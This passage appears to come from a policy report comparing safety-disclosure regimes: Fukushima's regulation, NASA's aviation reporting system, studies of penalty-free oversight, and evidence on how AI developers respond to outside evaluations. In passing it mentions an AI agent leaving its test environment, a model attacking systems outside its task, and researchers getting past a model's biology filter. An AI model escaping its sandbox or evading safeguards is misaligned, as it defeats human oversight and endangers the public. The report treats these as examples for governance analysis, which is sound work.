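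The majority replied that few people in Japan thought before 2011 that a seawall might not be enough. This argument is weak because TEPCO had not published its estimate, so outside experts could not discuss how to respond to it. Ideas for coping with a loss of power were also available abroad. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US ordered extra protective measures at its nuclear plants, and the National Diet's commission thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed those measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. It is uncertain whether watertight doors would have held against a wave larger than their designers expected, but the majority expected little of TEPCO when judging what it would have done.

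The majority also left out suspension, the minister's most drastic power. If the minister had learned of the estimate in 2008 and shut the reactors until TEPCO finished a wall, work on that scale would probably still have been under way in March 2011, with the reactors long since cold. The fuel from reactor 4, which was in a storage pool during maintenance, appears to have stayed covered even though nobody could add water for more than eight days. A shutdown might therefore have prevented the worst of the accident even if the planned wall was too low. An order in 2003, which Miura thought possible, might have done less in this respect, because TEPCO could have completed the work and restarted the reactors before the tsunami.

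After the ruling, the government's spokesman said he took it to mean that the state's failure to use its powers was "not illegal", the industry body JAIF reported. The majority did not go that far, and one of its members, Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, wrote that both TEPCO and the state had been excessively slow to examine the forecast. In December 2023 the Tokyo High Court followed the same reasoning on causation and left TEPCO solely liable to another group of evacuees, according to JURIST (2023).

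Judges have also disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers were liable. Less than a month after the Supreme Court's ruling, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $94 billion. It held that they could have prevented the disaster by taking the scientific data more seriously (Yamaguchi 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). A higher court later overturned that decision (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

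### Would earlier disclosure have been enough?

Telling NISA in 2008 would probably have changed little by itself. The best evidence is NISA's response in 2009. The calculations it received that year probably included the Jogan figure of more than 9 metres, well above the civil engineers' estimate. NISA had known since 2006 that such a wave could damage the reactor cores, but it did not ask TEPCO to build anything.

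The comparison is imperfect because a 15.7-metre wave, unlike a 9-metre one, would have risen above the ground on which the reactors stood. The higher figure would have been harder to dismiss, and a determined official could have used it to press for an order. But NISA showed little sign of wanting one. It let TEPCO miss the backcheck deadline, and the law did not require it to respond to an operator's findings, whereas the US Secretary of Energy must respond to the nuclear safety board's recommendations.

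Public disclosure might have done more. NISA did not publish or keep records of its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or its instructions to reconsider them, so outsiders could not know that the plant had a problem. Had the estimate been public, residents could have sued, and engineers could have proposed quicker remedies than a seawall. TEPCO feared lawsuits and forced shutdowns, which suggests that this pressure might have worked. Disclosure might equally have led to several more years of argument about whether the forecast was right, and the tsunami came less than three years after the estimate.

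### The reform of 2012

Parliament's commission recommended new rules for bringing old reactors up to current standards. It wanted a regulator independent of politics, the operators and the ministries that promoted nuclear power. It also recommended that this regulator keep minutes of its meetings with operators and disclose them to the public.

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the economy ministry, and amended the reactor regulation act. Under the new Article 43-3-23, the NRA can order safety measures when an existing plant fails the criteria for a permit, as well as when it fails the technical standards. This largely settles the dispute over Article 40. If an operator's new estimate shows that its site could flood, the regulator no longer has to establish that its powers cover basic design before it acts.

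Kanno explained in his opinion that tsunami protection now goes beyond keeping the site dry. Plants also make equipment watertight and plan for severe accidents caused by a tsunami, in case water gets past the wall. Miura believed the old law already required much the same precautions.

The NRA still depends on operators to do the calculations and hand over the results promptly. After the 2022 ruling, its chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, promised that the agency would keep gathering new information about natural hazards, which should make it less reliant on what a company chooses to send. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes the company's reform as "still only midway", and TEPCO's habits may take longer to change than the law.

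## Aviation reports sent to NASA because it cannot punish

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent more than two million reports of hazards and mistakes, including many of their own, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA cannot fine them, suspend their licences or order anyone to fix the problems they report. ASRS is the strongest case for sending safety findings to a body without enforcement power, because the same people had largely refused to use a similar scheme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them.

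### What United knew before TWA 514 crashed

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. When the plane was 44 miles from the airport, the controller cleared it for its approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

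About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They reported it to United's new internal safety programme, which promised anonymity, according to CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the airline's response in its accident report, which the FAA (2022) has put online. United contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future clear flights for the approach only about 30 miles out. It also asked several of its pilots to interpret the approach chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline made no recommendation to the FAA. United warned its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

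Better sharing might not have prevented the crash, because the FAA had known about the confusion for years. The Air Force had questioned the procedure in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. The Japanese nuclear regulator had also been warned before Fukushima and had not dealt with the problem.

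### Why pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline people for incidents they reported, except for cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that most aviation organisations opposed the programme anyway. It asked people to report their own mistakes to the agency that wrote the rules and punished people for breaking them. The organisations also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA had once withdrawn the immunity from a near-miss reporting scheme, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme.

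The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA studied human error in flying but had no power to regulate or punish, so it could act as an "honest broker" between the FAA and the people reporting. NASA began running the system on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

That rise is the best evidence that a recipient's lack of power makes people more candid. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so leniency alone cannot explain it. But when NASA came in, the main organisations of pilots and controllers also agreed to recommend the system to their members, after the FAA agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the data. Their support probably produced some of the extra reports.

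The reports were often frank. William Reynard, who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that more than 70% of them described human errors and that most reporters readily admitted their own.

### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard's account describe the process:

1. Anyone involved in flying can send a report, online or on paper. Most come from pilots, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators also use the system.
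2. Two analysts read it within five working days. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail but may not check the story with anyone else.
4. Staff remove the names of people and companies. They return the slip with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and later destroy the original report.
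5. Analysts classify what went wrong and add the report to a public database. Only about 20% of reports get this full treatment, according to InvestigateWest.
6. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it.
7. NASA publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter and in research studies.

By 1996 NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaking its promise to protect reporters' identities, according to CALLBACK, the reporting system's own newsletter.

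People who report get two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw it. The FAA can then record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent NASA a report within ten days and have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years.

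Originally, a single report extended the waiver to everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the figures replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases were lost because of how the FAA ran the system, for example by failing to check with NASA within 45 days.

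Aviation groups feared that without immunity people would stop reporting. After congressional hearings, the FAA compromised by protecting only people who filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation. People evidently remained candid under this narrower waiver, as the number of reports kept growing, from about 3,000 a year at first to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and to 106,087 in 2023. Reynard thought such a system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not without the rule against using the reports themselves as evidence.

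### How recipients respond to alerts

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA says it has no direct authority to correct safety problems, so it relies on others to act on its alerts.

In an early case near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a dark night and then directed him onto a new heading. The pilot was worried about the mountains and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, and it told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Eisenbraun describes a second case, at Tucson, in which a controller sent a pilot towards a mountain and the FAA again acted on NASA's warning. Both hazards resembled the one that destroyed flight 514.

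Many alerts concern smaller problems. About a quarter of those issued from 2014 to 2023 were about airport conditions and maintenance. In 2023, for instance, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for an active taxiway.

Most alerts get no reply. NASA (2016) counted 939 responses to the 2,212 alerts it issued from 2006 to 2015, or 42%. The FAA sent 325 of those responses. ASRS (2013) classed 27% of responses as "action taken as a result" of the alert and 11% as action that had begun earlier. If those are shares of the replies, and the two sets of figures are comparable, roughly one alert in nine led to a fix that NASA knew of and could attribute to the alert. The true share may be higher, because an airport can repaint a sign without writing back. No rule appears to require recipients to reply,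 as one requires the Secretary of Energy to answer the nuclear safety board.

### What the reports cannot measure

The number of reports does not show how often a hazard occurs. *ASRS*, a NASA paper that argues for confidential reporting, concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. Pilots have much more reason to file when they may have broken a rule than when they merely noticed a confusing sign. A rise in reports could mean more danger, more flights or an easier online form. Analysts cannot verify what they receive, and several people may report the same incident.

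It is also hard to show that the system has made flying safer. Bond claimed that the FAA had learned nothing significant from it and that much of the information was nearly a year old. He was trying to change the system at the time, but its supporters' evidence was also limited. Its advisory committee, drawn largely from the industry, found tangible safety benefits in 1979 but acknowledged that the system had not yet significantly changed aviation organisations. Reynard believed that it had prevented accidents but admitted that "it is impossible to document a non-event". Aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same decades, and there was no comparable national group of pilots without the system.

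The Las Vegas and Tucson changes are better evidence because we can trace each one from a report to a correction. They show that the system can remove particular hazards, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented.

Pilots' willingness to report a danger does not ensure that anyone deals with it. On 22 March 2026, an airliner at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway, killing two pilots. In *Please do something*, Ellis and Hicken (2026) found at least a dozen reports to NASA about hazards at LaGuardia over the previous two years. In one, from July 2024, a copilot described how controllers had cleared his plane to cross a runway while another was landing, then stopped it just in time. Another pilot wrote that controllers were "pushing the line" and begged someone to act. Regulators had not necessarily verified these reports,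 and nobody has shown that acting on them would have prevented the collision.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation reporting works partly because the people who report have little to lose commercially. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart may fear a penalty or embarrassment, and the system protects against both. An AI developer that reports a dangerous capability may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Removing the developer's name would offer little protection, since only a few companies build frontier models and the details would often identify the company. NASA warns of a similar problem in aviation, where airlines that run their own reporting schemes may be tempted to suppress findings that put them at a competitive disadvantage.

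Individual employees of AI companies are closer to pilots. An engineer could report that an agent had left its test environment, or that a colleague had switched off a monitor to save time, without having to defend the company's sales. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But a warning sent that way may never reach other developers, just as United's notice went only to its own crews. A confidential channel to an outside body that cannot punish might bring in more reports of near misses, including the engineers' own mistakes. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a handful of people may know about a particular test.

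Aviation also has a separate agency with power. NASA could promise safety from punishment only because the FAA had agreed not to use the reports against people, and its alerts were useful because the FAA could change procedures. AI institutes have at most part of this arrangement:

- **UK:** The institute cannot punish a developer, but no British agency has a clear power to suspend a release on the strength of its findings.
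- **US:** The testing centre belongs to the same department as the bureau that forced Fable 5 off the market. No public rule stops the bureau from using the centre's results against a developer, so companies have some reason to see the centre as pilots saw the FAA in 1975.
- **EU:** The AI Office both receives reports and helps enforce the law, as the FAA did, though the delays over Mythos are only weak evidence that this made Anthropic less willing to share.

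An AI reporting scheme modelled on NASA's would therefore need a written rule on how the body that can penalise developers may use their results. A complete ban on using them would encourage candour but leave the government unable to act on the most serious findings. Aviation avoids part of this problem by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. An equivalent rule for AI might protect reports of flaws that a developer is fixing, but not a decision to release a model with a known and serious danger.

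Sharing lessons would be the easiest feature to copy. When a developer privately fixes a weakness that an institute has found, other companies may be as exposed as TWA was after United warned only its own pilots. An institute that tests several companies' models could check the others for the same weakness and alert the affected developers. It would need agreements that let it pass on the technical lesson without naming the first company. It would also have to send some alerts only to developers, because a published description of a working attack could help criminals, unlike a warning about a confusing airport chart.

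## Measured effects of findings without sanctions

A single accident or repair can show how a safety finding changed a decision, or failed to, but not how often findings change decisions. Researchers have tried to measure this. One study of AI counts how often developers publicly respond to problems that outsiders find. Older studies of other industries measure what happened to pollution or workplace safety when inspectors came more often, companies made voluntary promises, or a regulator named offenders. None of these older studies tested a body quite like the AI institutes, and most involved a regulator that could punish companies.

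### How often AI developers respond in public

The AI figures come from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

| Which findings | Number |
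|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate response that the company publicly attributed to them | 25 |

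The other 154 significant findings, or 86.0%, had no such response. A response counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the outside finding. Casper and his co-authors judged hazards by the developers' own frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as trivial.

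The study counts a fix as a response only if the developer publicly credits the finding that prompted it. Suppose a university team publishes a way to get past a model's biology filter, and the developer retrains the filter a week later. If the developer says nothing, or announces "improved biology safeguards" without mentioning the team's work, the study records no response. The 86% is therefore the share of significant findings that received no public, credited response, and the share that companies ignored must be smaller.

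Companies may have responded to far more than 14% of significant findings, because they may have fixed some problems without saying so. If they quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no known response, the rate would be 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion. A developer that credits an outsider admits that its own testers missed something, and may also tell attackers where to look. But developers also have some reason to publicise their better responses, because they like to advertise their cooperation with government, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the fixes they made in 2025.

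The sample probably also understates what government institutes achieve, because it includes only published reports and institutes often report weaknesses to developers in confidence without ever publishing them. The 86% figure also combines government institutes with universities and private evaluators, and the study's summary gives no separate figure for the institutes. The institutes probably do better than academics, who usually test a model after its release and do not meet weekly with the people who maintain its filters.

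Other errors could make companies look more responsive than they are. A company might credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. Careful readers could also disagree about whether a response was "proportionate", for example when a company fixed one version of an attack but not closely related versions.

The 14% response rate looks less unusual when compared with aviation, where NASA could attribute a fix to roughly one in nine of its alerts. The two figures measure different things, and repainting a taxiway costs far less than redesigning a model's safeguards. But both are low partly because the recipients don't have to reply. If developers had to reply and say whether they had fixed the problem, the effect of findings would be easier to measure, even if no decisions changed. Belfer Center researchers recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled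 on oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance.

The study also looked for effects on government policy. It found documented government use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved action that was binding on a developer.

The count also leaves out problems that developers find themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers had run 68% of them in-house and helped fund some of the outside ones. Without a similar count for internal findings, we can't tell whether companies neglect outsiders' findings in particular or are slow to act on bad results in general.

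### More inspections at Indian factories

The Belfer count has no comparison group, so it cannot show what developers would have done without the findings. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in India that did have a comparison group. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at one group of industrial plants, and chose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied with pollution standards only slightly better than the others.

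The researchers think poor targeting explains the weak effect. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The extra visits went to clean and dirty plants alike. In a model of the regulator's behaviour fitted to the experimental data, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

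The Indian experiment tests the effect of more inspections while the regulator's powers stay the same. The extra visits achieved little even though the regulator had legal standards to enforce, which is discouraging for anyone who expects information alone to work. Boden's estimate for American coal mines in the 1970s was more encouraging, but those inspections were not randomly assigned. The Indian experiment is more reliable on the effect of extra random visits, but its estimate of a threefold advantage for targeted visits depends on the model's assumptions.

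An AI institute has only a few developers to watch, so unlike a pollution regulator it does not have to search for the worst offenders, but it still has to choose which models to test, for which dangers, and when. The Indian results suggest that an institute free to follow its suspicions would achieve more than one that runs the same test on every release. Developers currently restrict that freedom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies control the terms of outside evaluation, and that limits on time and information weaken evaluators' methods and findings.

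### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, is a close precedent for voluntary safety frameworks. The industry's reputation had worsened sharply after disasters such as the leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies suffered from the mistakes of careless ones.

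Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

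*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. It used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers emergency rules. That limit is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for relatively mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's weighted total with what they would expect from a facility of its size, in the same branch of the industry, in the same year. The difference showed how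 clean or dirty the facility was for its type, and its change from year to year showed whether the company was improving.

The study found no evidence that members improved faster because of the programme. Companies with dirtier facilities than others in their sector were also more likely to join. One explanation is that membership gave these companies a "smoke screen", making poor performers look much like good ones from outside and letting them point to their membership if something went wrong.

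The main weakness of the study is that companies chose whether to join. Some may have joined because they expected trouble, such as a lawsuit or a rise in emissions, which would make membership look ineffective. King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, but this does not correct for problems that arise around the time a company joins. The programme may also have helped companies outside it, because members were supposed to train and audit their suppliers and customers under its codes. If non-members became cleaner as a result, comparing the two groups would understate the benefit.

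The association later changed the programme. A defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The study therefore describes only the early version, which had no sanctions or outside checks. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

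AI developers' frameworks share the early programme's main flaw, which is that each company sets its own goals. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who decides. These weaknesses make it easy for a company to keep its promises only nominally. Responsible Care suggests that such promises may do little to change average behaviour, even when a chief executive signs a report on them every year.

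With so few AI developers, however, it is harder for one company's poor performance to go unnoticed. Everyone knows which company made a given model, and outsiders can test the model once it is public. When the UK institute publishes results for several companies' models, it reveals the kind of difference between companies that Responsible Care concealed. The comparison with the chemical industry fits better for models that companies use only internally, because outsiders can't test those and, in California, can't read the companies' summaries of the risks either.

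King and Lenox mention a contrasting arrangement in nuclear power, where the industry's own safety association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The association did not need the power to suspend operations because it could refer its findings to a regulator that had it. These two cases suggest that a voluntary body can have considerable influence if a regulator is willing to act on its findings, but they don't show how often such referrals work.

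### Surveillance and publicity

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

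This study partly separates the effect of a promise from the effect of the surveillance around it. Regulators decide whom to watch, so heavily watched facilities may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. The regulator could also punish violations, so the results don't show whether surveillance by a body without that power would work. For AI, the results give some support to both sides of the argument over voluntary agreements. A developer that agrees freely may be more committed than one that signs under threat, but the agreement will probably do less if nobody checks whether the developer complies. The finding about poor compliers is more worrying, because an institute has the least influence over developers that don't cooperate.

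Publicity about one company's violations can improve safety at companies that inspectors never visit. Matthew Johnson (2020) found that workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries after the US workplace safety regulator issued a press release naming a nearby employer with serious violations. The regulator generally issued a press release when the penalty exceeded a set amount, so Johnson could compare what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount. The violations in the two groups were much alike, so a sharp difference in what followed probably came from the publicity.

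Johnson's method gives better causal evidence than the comparisons in the chemical industry, but it measures the effect of publicity added to a fine. The regulator had found legal violations, and employers who read about these cases knew it could inspect and fine them too. An AI institute that publishes a bad result usually reports no violation and threatens no penalty. Employers may also have feared the reaction of their own workers, who bear the risk of an unsafe workplace. An AI company's customers might care as much as those workers about a model that attacks systems outside its task, but they will care less about a danger that falls mostly on strangers.

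The small number of AI developers could strengthen or weaken this effect. Every frontier company will notice when the UK institute publishes a damaging result about a competitor, whereas a press release about a factory may reach only local employers. But a study like Johnson's needs many similar cases on each side of a cutoff, and AI institutes will not produce enough of them for years, so even if publication does make developers more careful, this may be hard to prove. The US centre has also stopped publishing, which removes one of the few sources of evidence.

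### Do evaluation results change release decisions?

Some critics think evaluations have little effect on whether or how companies release their models. One reason is that developers seldom commit to a particular response to the results. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments in the twelve frameworks make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. If a company has not said which score would delay a launch, it can describe almost any score as acceptable.

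Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies. This would let evaluators see much more, but Broadband Breakfast says it is unclear whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes.

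Companies also have scientific reasons to discount a bad result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that they become less accurate when researchers test systems of many agents instead of single models. A developer may therefore be right to doubt that a failure in a simulation will happen in ordinary use. The same uncertainty applies to good results, but companies rarely postpone a launch because a reassuring test might be wrong.

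The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from developers. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when the most dangerous systems might arrive and how to make them safe. The essay argues that this disagreement warrants caution, so a developer should have to show that its model is safe. In practice, it argues, testing requires outsiders to show that the model is dangerous, and the model goes on sale if they run out of time.

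This objection is right about how most testing works today, but ending evaluations would not shift the burden of proof to developers. No American or British law requires them to prove a model is safe before release, and legislators would probably need evaluators' evidence to justify such a law. The danger is greater if officials treat a clean test as permission to release a model or companies cite one to argue against regulation. An institute can reduce that danger by stating what it did not test.

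Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can contribute to a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides whether to release a model. If so, counting cancelled releases would miss much of the benefit, because a successful evaluation lets the launch go ahead with better safeguards. The 2025 fixes support her account, although some came after the products were on sale.

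Some evaluations do change releases, so the sceptics are also wrong if they mean that none do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra after internal evaluations. Both companies acted on their own assessments. The sceptical view is more plausible for findings from outsiders, especially when acting on them would mean giving up a launch the company wants.

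Another defence is that the institutes' main purpose was never to change releases. AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. The National Cyber Security Centre used a test result in this way when it warned British organisations. The Belfer count supports this defence only weakly, since fewer than one in five adverse findings had a documented effect on policy. But the count would miss confidential briefings, as it does unannounced fixes.

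## Why some disclosures changed decisions and others did not

OpenAI repaired two flaws within a day, while TEPCO built no defences in the three years after it calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The Belfer Center's 14% response rate is an average, so it cannot explain this difference. The eight cases differ in who produced the findings, who could read them, whether anyone had to respond to them, and how much it cost to act.

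| Case | Voluntary or required | Whose findings | Published? | Duty to reply | Body with power to act | Cost of the fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Voluntary | Mostly the institute's | Selected findings | None | None with a clear power | Low for filters, high for a delay | Flaws fixed; no launch known to have been held back |
| US centre | Voluntary | Mostly the centre's | Stopped in June 2026 | None | Export control bureau in the same department | Low for the two 2025 flaws | Two flaws fixed in a day; small role in the Fable 5 suspension |
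| California summaries | Required | Developers' | No | None | No clear right to refer | High if internal use has to stop | No known change |
| Coal mines, 1941–52 | Required | Inspectors' | Allowed | None | State department; federal administrator in 1946–47 | Moderate, plus lost output | Probably fewer deaths overall; nobody closed Centralia in time |
| Los Alamos, 2013 | Required | The laboratory's and the Board's | Yes | Yes | Energy Department | Very high | Work stopped after a call from Washington; the reply shaped the restart |
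| Fluorinated chemicals | Required | Companies' | Partly, with gaps | None | EPA, which could seldom use its power; courts | Fairly low for 3M, probably higher for DuPont | 3M withdrew; DuPont withheld results and carried on |
| Fukushima | Requested, without legal force | TEPCO's | No | None | Minister, whose power officials disputed | Very high | No new defences before the tsunami |
| Aviation reports | Voluntary | Pilots', controllers' and mechanics' | Yes, without names | None | FAA | Mostly low | Particular hazards corrected; most alerts got no reply |

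No single factor separates the disclosures that changed decisions from those that did not. The law required DuPont to report, but the company kept quiet for about twenty years, while pilots reported freely under no obligation. At both Los Alamos and Centralia, officials with the power to stop work had the warnings. The cost of the fix comes closest to explaining the pattern, because operators often made cheap repairs once told of a problem but seldom accepted expensive ones without pressure. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since disasters leave much fuller records than quiet repairs.

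### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these features might combine. It makes the simplifying assumption that the developer cares only about cost.

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw shortly before a launch. Let p be the chance that the flaw causes serious harm, H the size of that harm in money, and s the share of it that the developer would bear itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. C is the cost of fixing the flaw or delaying the launch. A developer that tells nobody will act only when:

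psH > C

Sharing the finding with an institute changes both sides of this comparison. The institute's help saves the developer an amount h, for example because the testers have already worked out part of the repair. But somebody who can impose a cost R on the developer, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, may now learn that it did nothing. If the chance of that is q, the developer acts when:

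psH + qR > C − h

If there is a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm and the developer would bear a tenth of it, psH is $5 million. Suppose C is $40 million, h is $10 million and R is $100 million.

| Developer's choice ($ million) | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting | What it does | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 5 | 40 | Nothing | 5 |
| Shares, q = 0.05 | 10 | 30 | Nothing | 10 |
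| Shares, q = 0.4 | 45 | 30 | Fixes or delays | 30 |

The flaw's expected harm to society is $50 million, so the repair is worth making for society as a whole. A developer that does not share its evaluation leaves the flaw alone because it would bear only a tenth of that harm. Sharing the evaluation changes the developer's decision only if q exceeds 0.25.

A developer might prefer not to share because, on the same figures, sharing costs it $5 million more than silence when follow-up is weak and $25 million more when follow-up is strong. A voluntary arrangement has to offer side benefits worth at least that much, such as goodwill or expert help with other problems. Stronger follow-up makes a shared finding more likely to change the decision, but it also raises the side benefits needed.

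An intermediate value of q can be worse than a low or high one. At q = 0.2, the developer needs a side benefit of 20 before it will share, and it still doesn't fix the flaw. Once q passes 0.25, the developer fixes the flaw, and its cost stays at 30 however high q goes.

The conflict disappears if the repair costs little. If C is 12 instead of 40, a developer that doesn't share still makes no repair, because 12 is more than 5. With the institute's help, the repair costs only 2, so the developer makes it even if q is zero, and sharing leaves it better off by 3. This resembles the 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, where the companies had good reason to cooperate and to repair what the testers found.

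A duty to disclose works by making it expensive to withhold evaluations. If a developer that withholds them has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and follow-up is strong, the fine must exceed $125 million before sharing is cheaper. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The model assumes that the developer already knows p, which is often untrue. OpenAI had not found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so the American testers influenced it mainly by changing its view of the danger. TEPCO had a figure but refused to believe it. The model also treats a company as one person, but at Los Alamos the laboratory's director and the officials above him disagreed about whether work could continue.

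### Which conditions mattered

In the model, six conditions should make a disclosure more likely to change a decision: the fix takes few resources, the disclosure comes early, the reply is put on record, the matter can credibly be referred, people are protected when they speak candidly, and there is a duty to disclose.

Organizations most often acted on disclosures when the fix cost little. Airports repainted signs, AI developers retrained filters, and 3M gave up a small part of its sales. The clearest exception is the shutdown at Los Alamos, where the request came from the head of the agency that paid for the work.

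Early warning matters mostly because acting gets harder as a launch approaches. A developer that learns of a flaw before announcing a launch date can wait without disappointing anyone. But the Centralia Coal Company had years of warnings and responded badly to them, so extra time helps only if the operator is willing to act or someone else can push it to.

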